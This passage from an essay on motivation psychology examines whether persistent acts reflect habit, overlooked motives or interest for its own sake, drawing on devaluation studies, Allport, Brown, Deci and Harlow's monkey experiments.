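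Half of the volunteers did two eight-minute sessions on one day. The other half did four sessions a day for three days, six times as much. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the scanner for three minutes in which no food appeared. The one-day group pressed less for the food they were tired of. The three-day group kept pressing for it about as much as for the other food, although their ratings showed that they were tired of it too.

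This looked like a human version of Adams's result, but each group had only 16 people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. Two of them used Tricomi and colleagues' task, with at least 24 people in each group.

Their other experiments used different rewards. In one, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. If practice had produced a habit, the students with more of it should have been more likely to press the pedal for the safe wrist, but they were not. Another experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise, with the same result. (*Enhanced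 Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) also found no effect of giving people five times as much avoidance training, though all of it took place in a single session.)

Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger test of the original task in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. Laboratories in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv analysed data from 306 people. Three days of training made no reliable difference at any site. On average, both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, which suggests they were still pursuing a goal.

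When Pool and colleagues looked at individuals, they found a split that was not visible in the averages. 94 people had clearly cut back on the devalued snack, and 212 had changed little or not at all. This second group included 68% of the people trained for one day and 71% of those trained for three. They suggested that most people had formed a habit on the first day, so further training could add little.

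Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, had 123 people do the task in a scanner, because the scanner itself might have affected the 2009 results. It could have made people more stressed, for instance, or given them a more distinctive setting to attach a habit to. As before, training had no effect on how people responded to devaluation, and most people in both groups did not adjust.

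Three larger studies did not find the effect of training, but in two of them most people kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten too much of. They may have been acting from habit, or they may still have had a reason to press.

### Replacing the snacks with money

In July 2026, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argued in *The evaluation of devaluation* that most of these people still had a reason to keep pressing. They did not have to eat the snacks they earned during the test. Someone who was full might still want corn chips for later, or think that earning more would count as doing well in the experiment. Others may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to get the experiment over with. Some may have pressed because they were bored.

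There is evidence that being able to save a reward matters. Eder and Dignath had people learn to work for two lemonades, then made one taste bad. When people had to drink their earnings straight away, a picture associated with the spoiled lemonade no longer prompted them to work for it. When they could take the bottles home, the picture lost its effect at first but later regained it. Smokers who have just had a cigarette also keep working for more, and they know they will want one again soon.

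Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced food with money. They recruited 123 students in Málaga and excluded 16 who had not learned which picture went with which reward, leaving 107. The students pressed keys to earn images of gold bars and diamonds, each worth the same amount, and could take home up to €15. Fifty-five students did two blocks of training on one day, and the other 52 did twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis in which one of the two rewards would now reduce their money. The students rated how pleasant they found each reward and did a short test in which neither reward appeared.

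After the announcement, a student who kept pressing for gold would expect to lose money, so saving gold for later was no longer a good reason to press. The announcement also did not change the value of the other reward, whereas eating a large bowl of corn chips can put people off chocolate as well.

Extra training again did not make behaviour more habitual. Both training groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost them money, and the difference between them was not statistically reliable. The researchers had also predicted that the students would form a single, goal-directed group, but the analysis divided them into two, and this time the less responsive group was the minority.

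| | One day of training | Three days of training |
|---|---|---|
| Students who clearly adjusted | 31 (56%) | 40 (77%) |
| Students who adjusted less | 24 (44%) | 12 (23%) |

These figures are a problem for the idea that one day of training is enough to form a habit of maximum strength. If it were, the numbers in both columns would be similar, but the students with more training were more likely to adjust. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the extra days made these students more familiar with the task and less likely to be confused by the announcement.

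Most of the students who adjusted less still cut back on the devalued reward, and on average they adjusted about as much as the responsive groups in the earlier studies. The 34% in this study is not directly comparable with the 69% in Pool and colleagues' study, because the two studies drew the line between groups in different places.

### Who kept pressing?

The students who adjusted less also gave the devalued reward higher ratings. There is little reason to like a gold bar that costs you money, so some of them had probably misunderstood or missed the announcement. Across all 107 students, those who rated the two rewards further apart tended to shift their pressing more, with a correlation of 0.32. The students gave their ratings before the test, so they can't have made them up afterwards to justify their pressing.

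Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the earlier data. People whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen further, relative to the other snack, adjusted their pressing more. The correlation was 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'. They found no such correlation with how much people's hunger had fallen.

In Gera and colleagues' study, the people who kept pressing still liked the devalued snack more than other participants did. In Pool and colleagues' study, they seemed instead to have lost interest in the other snack as well, though this difference was no longer reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Someone who has lost interest in both snacks may press equally for each, which counts as habit on the standard measure.

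Pool and colleagues had checked that the meal worked, and average liking for the devalued snack had fallen sharply at every site. But the average can fall even if the meal doesn't work for everyone. If four people in ten like the snack six points less and the other six like it as much as before, the average falls by 2.4 points. Those six would still have good reason to keep pressing.

The measure of adjustment is itself flawed because people who press slowly can't score highly. It subtracts the change in pressing for one reward from the change for the other. Someone who presses once every five seconds for each reward, then stops only for the devalued one, scores 0.2. Someone who presses three times a second for each, then slows to twice a second only for the devalued one, scores 1. The first person looks more habitual despite having given up the devalued reward entirely. In their own data,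 Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found students who never pressed for the devalued reward during the test but had still been placed in the unresponsive group.

The same three errors that could mislead an observer about the sailor could therefore occur in these experiments. A participant might still like corn chips, and so still have the goal. A student might have misread the announcement and not know that the goal is gone. Someone else might be saving snacks for later, while the experimenter had an immediate meal in mind. In each case the pressing is an ordinary instrumental act, and it would be a mistake to call it a habit, let alone a drive.

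### The case for rapid habits

The reanalysis doesn't settle the matter. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 accounts for only 4% to 10% of the differences between people, though the true connection may be stronger because ratings are a crude measure of what someone wants. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. They also had no comparison group that ate snacks, so the better results with money could have come from using an announcement instead of a meal. An announcement may make people think harder about what they are doing. The researchers reply that the tasks that have shown an effect of training on human habits also used explicit instructions.

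Pool and colleagues had another reason to think that habits can form quickly. Among the 199 people who filled in questionnaires, extra training seemed to make those with little anxiety and worry more habitual, while the more anxious ones looked habitual after one day. Stress might therefore speed up habit formation. But the result was exploratory, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues could not reproduce it. Pool and colleagues had also acknowledged that they could not make people eat the snacks, and that pressing a key took so little effort that people might not have cared whether they did it.

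*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (2026) reports that patterns of activity during learning in the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain that Tricomi and colleagues had also linked to habit, predicted which of 199 people would later fail to adjust. This suggests that the people who kept pressing differed from the rest before the test began. It is less clear how they differed, since people who pay little attention to the rewards, or who mean to keep the snacks, might also show distinctive activity while they learn. Gera and colleagues found no link between habitual behaviour and structural or functional changes in the putamen.

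Failing to find a habit doesn't prove that none has formed, either. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar surroundings, while laboratory training packs many repetitions into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room. People may also form a habit and then override it. Participants in the snack and money experiments could press at their own pace, which gave them time to remember that they no longer wanted the reward.

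Experiments that limit preparation time have found the effect of training that the others missed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a study by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned four responses to four pictures, in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the pictures. People with more practice gave the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people who had practised one set of responses more heavily than another. They were biased towards that set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. We would expect this of a habit that people can override once they have time to think. If they had come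 to want the more practised responses for their own sake, two more seconds should not have made much difference.

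## What if the observer has named the wrong motive?

A habit can keep an act going when the agent wants nothing from it. Often, though, the agent does want something, and the observer has removed something other than what the agent wants. A misidentified motive is one that an observer wrongly believes is behind an act, so removing it leaves the real motive in place. For example, the sailor's wage would be a misidentified motive if he really went to sea to get away from his family.

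The observer can also be right about why the act began and wrong about what keeps it going. Suppose a man starts going to a café every morning to read the free newspaper, and later goes because he likes one of the waitresses. He will keep coming if the café stops buying the paper, but would stop if the waitress found another job. His visits are still a means of seeing her, so an act can outlast its first motive without becoming an end in itself. Allport's everyday cases mostly show that the first motive has gone, which leaves open whether another ordinary motive has replaced it.

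### The miser, the businessman, the craftsman and the mother

Allport suggests that the miser may have learned to be thrifty when he was desperately poor, yet he hoards more and more now that the need has passed. But someone who has gone hungry may think he is likely to be poor again, and savings protect him against that. Being rich doesn't remove this motive, because he wants to stay rich. An observer could test this by arranging an income for life that doesn't depend on his savings, and waiting until he trusts it. If he was saving as insurance, he should start to spend, or at least stop adding to his savings. If he is just as reluctant to part with banknotes that have gone out of circulation, insurance is not the reason.

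Allport's businessman works until he is ill, and sometimes until he is poor again, in order to carry out his plans. His poverty doesn't show that he had stopped working for money, because people who lose their money on a venture usually expected it to pay. We would need to know what he believed when he invested. He may also want to keep his standing in the town, which he would lose by retiring. One test would be for his partners to offer him a grand title and a seat at every dinner if he left the decisions to them. The offer should tempt him if he works for standing, but if he is absorbed in the business he should refuse it, and he might happily spend an evening on a problem for which somebody else will get the credit.

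The craftsman is a harder case, because Allport stipulates that neither his security nor other people's praise still depends on his high standards. But his opinion of himself may still depend on them. If he would be ashamed of a bad joint, careful work is a way of avoiding shame. Finishing the back of a drawer that no customer will see would rule out praise as his motive, but not avoiding shame. His behaviour after a failure would be more informative. A man who is protecting his self-respect should keep going back to the piece he spoiled, and become less eager once an expert assures him he is first-rate. A man who loves the work should be at least as keen to start something new as to return to the spoiled piece.

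He might also enjoy being good at things in general. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the American psychologist Robert White's proposal that people have an inborn need to have an effect on their surroundings, and that this need leads them to play and explore. If the craftsman has only this general need, another skilled trade should satisfy him once he has mastered it. If he misses woodworking while doing well at watchmaking, his interest is more specific than White's proposal can explain.

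In Allport's example, a mother first looks after her unwanted child for practical reasons, such as fear of the law and the neighbours' opinion, and the hope that he will support her in old age. These reasons all disappear. The child grows up to be a criminal who costs her money, and the neighbours think she indulges him, but she still stands by him. Guilt could explain this, if she believes her early coldness made him what he is. In that case, convincing her that she was not to blame should weaken her devotion.

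But suppose the mother simply loves her child. Then she has a real motive, and the question is whether it grew out of the chores, as Allport thought, or was an ordinary parental attachment that arrived late. We can't tell by watching her now, because she would love him either way. It would help to compare mothers who did the daily care themselves with mothers who lived with their children but left that care to a nurse. If both groups came to love their children equally, daily care would not be what created the love.

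### Anxiety about money

In Young and Brown's article, Brown reports a theory that people seek money to relieve a learned anxiety about lacking it. This is the most developed alternative to explaining the miser's behaviour by a love of money. The mechanism is the same as in Mowrer's account of the rat that jumps to end a warning buzzer, except that the signal is an empty wallet. Some theorists likewise proposed that people and animals seek company to relieve the anxiety that isolation causes.

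Even a large fortune might not remove the miser's anxiety, because he can always imagine losing the money. He would look as if he wanted money for its own sake, although he wanted it only to feel safe.

Allport could reply that this concedes his main point. The miser's original problem was poverty, he is no longer poor, and something he acquired along the way now motivates him. Whether that counts as functional autonomy depends on whether the anxiety or the hoarding has become independent. The anxiety may have persisted after the poverty that produced it ended, but the man still hoards to relieve that anxiety, so anything else that made him feel safe should work just as well. McDougall would add that fear is an old motive with a new trigger.

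Brown lists three signs psychologists usually use to recognise a motivating state. The state energises a fairly wide range of behaviour, acts followed by its end become more likely, and acts followed by its onset become less likely. We could check the miser for all three. News of a falling bank balance should make him jumpier at a sudden noise, he should readily learn a new act that restores the balance, and he should come to avoid whatever brings him bad news about money. Brown's evidence that fear works like this comes from experiments with shocks. He cites no comparable experiment on money, so the explanation is plausible but has much less support than the account of fear it is modelled on.

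Brown also noticed that psychologists are selective about where they find learned drives. They credit musicians, scientists and theologians with them, but not prostitutes or garbage collectors, who can be equally persistent. When a garbage collector keeps working, we look for ordinary reasons, such as the wage or the company of the crew. The same search might turn up ordinary reasons for the musician. (Allport is less open to this charge than most, since his list includes misers and people with tics.)

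### One act with several goals

An observer can be wrong to name a single motive even when the agent has it. Brown's office worker, whose hard work brought him praise, a raise and a frustrated rival, might keep working after losing any one of these. An observer who records only whether he works would see no change, but one who records how much he works might. Suppose he normally works 50 hours a week, but works 44 when there is no prospect of a raise, 48 when his boss stops praising him, and 50 when his rival moves away. These invented figures would suggest that money matters to him, praise matters a little and the rival was never important. They would also show that no single motive accounts for most of the 50 hours, so the 44 he works without a raise are not evidence that he loves office work.

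### Working for food when food is free

Some animals work for food when the same food is free, which looks even more like work for its own sake. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. In 1963, the American psychologist Glen Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever for food, giving each between 40 and 1,280 rewarded presses. He then let them choose between the lever and a dish full of the same food. Rats still pressed the lever, and those that had made more rewarded presses earned a larger share of their food that way. Allen Neuringer reported in 1969 that pigeons as well as rats would work with free food in front of them, and concluded that producing food can be its own motive and its own reward. Contrafreeloading is common but not universal. When Mikel Delgado and colleagues offered 17 pet cats a food puzzle and an open tray in 2021, the cats ate most of their food from the tray.

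If food is the only goal, these animals break the rule for stopping. They should always choose the dish, which provides food with certainty and almost no effort. Neuringer's conclusion would follow if the lever and the dish differed in no other way, but they differ in several other ways.

Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus proposed in 1997 that the animals are gathering information. In the wild a food source can run out, and an animal is then better off if it already knows of another. Suppose, as an invented example, that the dish is empty one day in 20. On that day, a rat that already knows the lever works avoids a search that would take 40 units of effort. Knowing about the lever therefore saves an average of 40 ÷ 20 = 2 units a day. If a press takes 0.5 units more effort than eating a mouthful from the dish, up to four presses a day would be worthwhile. The proposal also explains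 why animals tend to work less for food when they are hungrier or when the work is harder, since they then have less effort to spare for gathering information.

Information-seeking is less good at explaining why an animal would earn a large part of its food. A rat learns almost nothing from its hundredth press on a lever that has never failed. Jensen's most experienced rats had the least left to learn about the lever, yet they pressed the most, which is what we would expect if practice had produced a habit. The rat may also have learned to like the click of the feeder, which has regularly come just before food and which the dish doesn't provide. Or, after eating 1,280 pellets from the feeder, it may be wary of a dish that appeared yesterday.

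An experimenter could test whether a rat presses a lever for information, for the click it makes, or out of habit. If the rat presses for information, it should press more for a while after the lever's payoff changes, and less once the payoff has been steady for weeks. If it presses for the click, it should leave the lever for the dish when eating from the dish also produces a click. If it presses out of habit, it should keep pressing even after it has come to dislike the lever's pellets. A rat that seeks information or clicks has a goal that the experimenter overlooked, and neither explanation requires pressing to have become an end in itself.

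### Deci's puzzles

With people, an experimenter can try to remove every outside reason for an act at once. The psychologist Edward Deci built a method on this idea, and later researchers used it to measure intrinsic motivation. Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, counts people as intrinsically motivated when they get no apparent reward from an activity except the activity itself. The resulting free-choice measure is the time someone spends on a task when they are alone, believe nobody is watching, have other things to do and have no incentive to continue.

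In Deci's first experiment, as Ryan and colleagues describe it, 24 students came to three sessions and assembled blocks into shapes shown in drawings. Midway through a session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext and told the student to do anything they liked. There were magazines on the table and more puzzles to solve. An observer secretly recorded how many seconds the student spent on the puzzles. In the second session, Deci paid half of the students a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told those students the budget had run out.

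From the first session to the third, the paid students' free time on the puzzles fell relative to the unpaid students'. Deci concluded that the money had left them less interested in the puzzles than before. The difference was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues admit that a leading journal would be very unlikely to publish the study today.

Deci's second experiment used two teams of four headline writers on a college newspaper. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team continued to get faster, while the paid team improved little after the payments ended. Deci measured motivation by speed, which is a weaker measure than how people spend their free time, because someone who dislikes writing headlines also has a reason to finish quickly. Judged by speed, Allport's factory hands, who kept up a faster pace after their bonus ended,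 would also seem to enjoy their work.

Later experiments supported the main finding much better than Deci's own did. Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron called the finding a myth in a 1996 review. Three years later, Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that when people expected a reward and had to do the task to get it, the reward usually reduced the free time they spent on the task afterwards. Ryan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to errors in the earlier review, but Ryan was a party to the dispute.

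None of this shows what the free time measures. Deci's method treats persistence without an outside reward as evidence of interest, so it has the same weakness as Allport's inference. The experimenter removes the money but may leave other motives in place. Ryan and colleagues point out that students left alone in the middle of an experiment may still feel that they have to perform. A student who expects more puzzles after the break also has a reason to practise. The method can also underestimate interest, because someone who has just worked hard for pay may want a rest. Measuring free time again a day later could distinguish tiredness from a lasting loss of interest.

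One check is to ask people how much they enjoyed the task. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) cite a correlation of 0.42 between free time spent on the task and reported interest in one study, and 0.44 between free time and enjoyment in another. They add that other research has not always found such strong links. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the differences between people. Some of the rest is noise, since people are imperfect judges of their own enjoyment, but other motives could explain much of it.

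Brain activity provides another check. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned volunteers in Japan while they played a stopwatch game. Some expected money for doing well, and others received a similar sum as a surprise. In a second session without payment, those who had expected money showed less activity in brain regions that respond to reward. According to Ryan and colleagues, volunteers with less activity in these regions also spent less of their free time on the game. This suggests that the free time people spend on a task reflects how rewarding they find it. It doesn't show what they find rewarding about it, because proving oneself could produce the same brain activity as having fun.

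### Persisting to save face

Ryan, Koestner and Deci tested that possibility in 1991. They compared ego-involved people, whose sense of their own worth depended on doing well, with people who were concentrating on the task itself. The ego-involved people spent less free time on the task than the others when both groups heard that they had done well, but more when the feedback did not confirm this. In a third experiment, ego-involved people similarly tended to persist less after praise and more after no feedback.

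This is the pattern we should expect if the behaviour is instrumental. People who want to prove their ability have good reason to carry on while they are still in doubt, but none once they have proved it. An observer who saw only the people still in doubt, with no money at stake and nobody apparently watching, would have counted them as the most intrinsically motivated of all.

Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003) explain in *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* that, in the conditions where the researchers expected genuine interest, people who reported enjoying the task more also spent more free time on it. Among people who were ego-involved and had done badly, free time and reported interest were unrelated. They add that the original measure could not detect the problem because an experimenter can announce that there will be no more money but has no comparable way to remove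 someone's need to prove themselves.

A correlation describes a group, so this method can't show why any one person persisted. Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci suggested a way round this in 1996. They reasoned that people who enjoy puzzles will look for new ones, while people whose pride is hurt will go back to the puzzles they did badly on.

Vansteenkiste and Deci tried both methods on 80 students. Sixteen worked on the puzzles alone. The other 64 believed they were racing someone in the next room for $3, although the room was empty and the experimenter had decided the result beforehand. Some of the losers also heard they had done better than 70% of earlier participants, and some of those losers got $3 for it. All the students then had six minutes to themselves. The table gives the average for each group of 16.

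| Group | Enjoyment (1 to 7) | Seconds on new puzzles | Seconds on old puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 5.31 | 205 | 18 |
| Won | 5.34 | 217 | 7 |
| Lost | 4.62 | 95 | 28 |
| Lost, but heard they had done well | 5.42 | 200 | 34 |
| Lost, but heard they had done well and got $3 | 5.15 | 66 | 78 |

The losers spent more time on old puzzles than the other students, as the researchers had predicted. In the last group, old puzzles took up more than half the time students spent on puzzles, compared with 3% among the winners. The groups differed in what the experimenter had told them, but they had taken about equally long to solve the puzzles during the race, so worse performance does not explain why the losers returned to old puzzles.

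The losers who heard that they had done well spent 233 seconds on puzzles and the winners spent 224, so the two groups would look equally interested on the original free-choice measure, which counts total time. But the losers spent about five times as long as the winners on puzzles they had already seen.

The evidence that old and new puzzles reflect different motives is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed. Enjoyment correlated at 0.23 with time on new puzzles and 0.05 with time on old ones, but with only 80 students, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. So could the gap in the correlation between enjoyment and total puzzle time, which was 0.34 among students who won or worked alone and 0.16 among those who lost. A minority of students spent a long time on the old puzzles and most spent hardly any, which makes the averages unstable. A student may also go back to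 an old puzzle because it was a good one. The method improves on counting seconds, but we can't reliably use it to tell why a particular student kept going.

### When the substitute is as speculative as the drive

A defender of Allport can fairly object that ego involvement is an unusually good substitute motive, because Ryan, Koestner and Deci could produce it, predict when it would make people stop, and look for it in what people said about the task. Nobody has done this for the miser's fear of poverty or the mother's guilt. Allport attributes a much more doubtful proposal to Freud, that the miser's thrift is a symptom of sexual perversion. A plain love of hoarding would be a less extravagant guess than that.

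Some of Brown's alternatives are hardly more definite. Brown thought that psychologists might explain power-seeking without any learned drive, by supposing that society has repeatedly rewarded it, but he conceded that the reinforcement was "as yet largely unspecifiable". Ryan and colleagues make a similar complaint about attempts to explain curiosity by rewards that nobody has noticed. One can always suppose that there were some, so the explanation doesn't tell us what to expect. It also has to deal with experiments in which animals put up with pain, or went without food and water, for a chance to explore. (These help Allport only indirectly. An animal's curiosity may be a motive that needs no further reward, but it did not start out as a means to something else.)

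Brown also argued that every positive goal can be redescribed as an escape from something unpleasant. A desire for food becomes a wish to stop being hungry, and even hope becomes discomfort at lacking the thing hoped for. Allport's musician, who longs for his instrument after a forced absence, would then be trying to end the distress of not playing. Like the herding instinct in Brown's example, this distress explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that he wants to play. The same objection applies to explaining the miser's hoarding by anxiety, unless there is other evidence that he is anxious.

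Allport argued that the bodily basis of conditioning was no better established than that of the independent motives he proposed, so his critics could not assume their own explanation was the safer one. That was reasonable in 1937, but it is a weaker defence now against explanations based on fear, because Miller, Kalish and others later showed that fear can be learned, that it motivates new acts and that its strength depends on the animal's history. His argument still has some force against people who apply these findings to misers without measuring any fear.

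Suppose the miser is guaranteed his income for life, trusts it, sleeps well, is no more nervous than anyone else when the markets fall, and still hoards as before. A critic who then suggests that he is unconsciously anxious is protecting a theory rather than explaining the hoarding. Allport's explanation would now be more likely, but so would the possibility that the man hoards from habit.

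## What would show that an act is now done for its own sake?

Evidence for a motive has to come from what the agent does besides the act itself. The miser would put away more money whether he loved hoarding or did it from habit. But if he loves it, he should be willing to do unfamiliar things in order to go on hoarding, and a habit would give him no reason to do them.

### Brown's criteria

Brown's main criteria are the three signs of a motivating state that we could look for in the miser. They are easier to see in simpler cases.

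1. It energises varied behaviour. Hungry animals run, sniff, claw, bite and whimper more, and sometimes even drink more. People who are squeezing a hand grip do better at mental arithmetic and have a stronger knee jerk.
2. Its removal after a response rewards that response. If a bright light goes off whenever an albino rat presses a lever, the rat may press more often.
3. Its onset after a response punishes that response. A child who reaches for a lit match and burns a finger will probably stop reaching for matches.

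The first criterion requires varied behaviour because an increase in a single response has too many possible causes. A rat might press a lever harder because of practice, or because it expects food. Either cause less easily explains why the rat also runs faster and jumps higher at a sudden noise.

Brown's fourth criterion, which he considered the least satisfactory, is that people sometimes call a condition motivational because they can't explain its effects in any other way. He thought this would be useful only if we understood the other causes of behaviour much better than we do. Inferring a drive from persistence relies on this criterion alone.

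The second and third criteria work for unpleasant states such as hunger and fear, but not for enjoyment. If a sailor is happy at sea, we can't reward him for coiling a rope by ending his happiness, or punish him by making him happy. In Young and Brown's article, Brown accepted that inherently positive conditions would fail both criteria. But he redescribed every positive goal as an escape from something unpleasant, so the condition to test would be the sailor's longing when he is stuck ashore. That longing should make him generally restless, and he should learn whatever gets him a place on a ship and avoid whatever keeps him in port.

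Someone who misses the sea may sail to relieve an unpleasant state, but another man might love sailing whenever he gets the chance and hardly think about it otherwise. He sails for its own sake, though no unpleasant state drives him to it. The rats that pressed a bar for a pulse of current to the brain may have been similar. They stopped promptly when James Olds switched off the current, and a hungry rat on its way to food would stop at the spot where it received the current. An act is done for its own sake if the agent would choose it without expecting anything further from it, so it need not come from a drive in the strict sense.

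### Five practical tests

One test is whether an animal will learn something new to get the chance to perform the act. Imagine a rat that has pressed a lever so often that it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. The experimenter retracts the lever and hangs up a chain. Pulling the chain brings the lever back for 30 seconds, but pressing the lever still produces nothing. A rat that values pressing should learn to pull the chain, but one that presses only out of habit has no reason to. Some rats might pull a chain out of curiosity, so a second group should have a chain that does nothing and a lever that returns just as often. Miller's frightened rats passed a similar test when they learned to press a bar to leave the white compartment, which showed that they wanted to get out.

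**Accepting a shock.** The American psychologist Carl Warden put an electrified grille between a rat and something it might want, such as food, water or a mate, and counted how often the rat crossed. The same method could measure the value of an act. Suppose a rat sees a 1% chance of getting food worth 10 from a disconnected lever, so that hope is worth only 0.1. If the effort of pressing has a value of -0.05 and the shock has a value of -1, the hope could justify the press but not the shock. A rat that crosses the grille to reach the lever must be getting something else from pressing, or be more hopeful than we thought. The shock should come before the act, because a habitual act may continue whatever follows it.

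A craftsman who has to leave a cabinet half-built and returns to it the next morning without being asked evidently wants something from it, but he may only want it finished. To find out, we could have an equally good joiner finish it overnight. The craftsman should be pleased if he only wanted a finished cabinet, but disappointed if he wanted to build one.

A sailor whose usual shipping line won't take him might look for another way to sail, such as applying to another line, crewing a friend's yacht or building a dinghy. We can learn as much from what he accepts as a substitute as from how hard he looks. A man who went to sea for companionship might be content with a job in a harbour bar, but someone who loves sailing would not.

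Habits and responses to anticipatory cues depend on stimuli the agent has met before, so an act that reappears in an unfamiliar setting, with none of those stimuli present, needs another explanation. Some of these stimuli are internal, such as hunger. If a rat has always pressed a lever when hungry, the experimenter has to feed it as well as move it to a new box, because otherwise the hunger is still present.

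Failing a test is less informative than passing it, because a rat that likes pressing may still fail. It may be too frightened in a strange box to look for a lever, or it may never discover what the chain does.

Passing all five tests still doesn't show that an act is done for its own sake, because agents will also learn, make sacrifices and search for something that serves an ordinary goal. Suppose that before testing we think there is a 20% chance that the agent loves the act, a 20% chance that it has some ordinary motive we haven't identified, and a 60% chance that it acts from habit. Suppose an agent with either motive passes all the tests 90% of the time, and one with only a habit passes 5% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance of a habit falls to 8%, but the two motives are still equally likely, at 46% each.

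To tell love of an act from an unidentified motive, we have to give the agent the outcome without the act, such as company ashore for the sailor. Suppose that someone with an unidentified motive would still go to sea 20% of the time, perhaps because we guessed the motive wrongly, and that anyone else would do so 90% of the time. If the sailor still goes to sea, the chance that he loves sailing rises from 46% to 72%.

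### Monkeys that solved puzzles without food

*Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (Harry Harlow, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer, 1950) describes the best-known experiment on acts done for their own sake. The experimenters put a mechanical puzzle in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for 12 days. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover, and there was nothing inside. On days 13 and 14, the experimenters compared these monkeys with four others without this practice.

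With practice, the monkeys came to solve the puzzle in less than a minute about two-thirds of the time, according to Zviran's short summary of the experiment, *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*. Nobody had taught them the solution or given them food or attention for finding it. When the experimenters later rewarded them with raisins, the monkeys made more errors and solved the puzzle less often.

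This is good evidence that monkeys will work at a puzzle, and get better at it, without a food reward. The result with the raisins is harder to interpret. If the monkeys had been hoping for food all along, real food should have helped them, but they made more errors. Those errors don't show that the raisins had made the puzzle less interesting, because a monkey that expects a raisin may tug at the cover before it has dealt with the pin and the hook.

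The experiment includes few of the five tests. The puzzle was already in the cage, so the monkeys didn't have to learn anything new to reach it, and they made only a little effort. They may have just wanted something to do, in which case any other toy would have worked as well. Offering them a choice between the puzzle and a box of loose objects would help show whether they wanted to work latches in particular.

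Robert Butler's experiments, which Brown describes, come closer to the access test. Butler put a monkey in a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, a locked yellow one and an unlocked blue one. The monkeys learned to push the blue door for only about 30 seconds' view of the laboratory, and most of them kept doing so for many hours. They also opened the door more often after longer periods with nothing to see.

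Harlow attributed the monkeys' door-opening to a drive to explore the visible world, aroused by the sights outside. Brown pointed out that a monkey can't see those sights until it has opened the door, so they can't prompt it to push. He suggested that the monkeys might have heard noises from the laboratory, learned to anticipate the view, or felt anxious at being shut in. Seeing a familiar room might calm an anxious monkey, whereas monkeys would not learn to open a door to see a large dog. If anxiety was the reason they opened the door, looking out was a means of feeling safe. An experimenter could test this by letting the monkeys live in the box until they were at ease there, then checking whether they still opened the door.

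Experiments on rats had a similar problem. Rats learned which arm of a maze led to a large box full of wooden blocks, but the box also gave them more room to run, and rats will work for a chance to run. Chapman and Levy controlled for the extra space and concluded that novelty could still be rewarding, though not when the rats were hungry.

Brown also thought psychologists were too quick to name a drive once they had seen the behaviour. They credited an animal with curiosity if it approached a strange object and with fear if it kept away. Butler's finding about time without anything to see partly avoids this problem, because the experimenter can measure that time before the monkey touches the door.

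### Was the motive to manipulate acquired?

Even if the monkeys enjoyed working latches, this wouldn't support Allport's claim that such motives grow out of acts that began as means to something else. Harlow and his colleagues had not rewarded the monkeys with food for solving the puzzle before testing their interest in it, and they suggested that a manipulation drive might be as basic as hunger.

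Woodworth had a similar view of activity in general. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) note that he counted moving about and exploring as part of an animal's native equipment. In Young and Brown's article, Young gives the example of a young bird, which makes considerable progress in flying before it uses flight to hunt. The bird first flies for the sake of flying and only later to get food, which is the reverse of what happened to Allport's sailor.

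The puzzle experiment doesn't prove that the monkeys' interest was inborn, either. They could have learned earlier in life that prying things open often reveals food. To show that an interest grew out of instrumental use, an experimenter would need to compare animals that had performed the act to get a reward with animals that had performed it just as often without one. At the start, neither group should be willing to work for a chance to perform the act. If only the first group were willing later, when they no longer wanted the reward and knew that the act no longer produced it, the result would support Allport.

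Myers and Miller made this kind of comparison in 1954, while looking for a learned drive based on hunger. Rats that had found food in one half of a box learned to touch a door to get into that half, but so did rats that had never found food there. If only the first group had learned, the result would have been good evidence of such a drive. The simplest explanation was that all the rats wanted to explore.

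### Does naming a motive explain anything?

Psychologists often attribute the monkeys' puzzle-solving to a need for competence, a basic motive to master one's surroundings. Murayama and Jach, in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that this doesn't explain what the need is or how it makes a monkey pull a pin. They call this the black-box problem. The explanation treats the monkey as if it contained a smaller agent that wanted to solve puzzles, and we would then have to explain why that agent wanted to.

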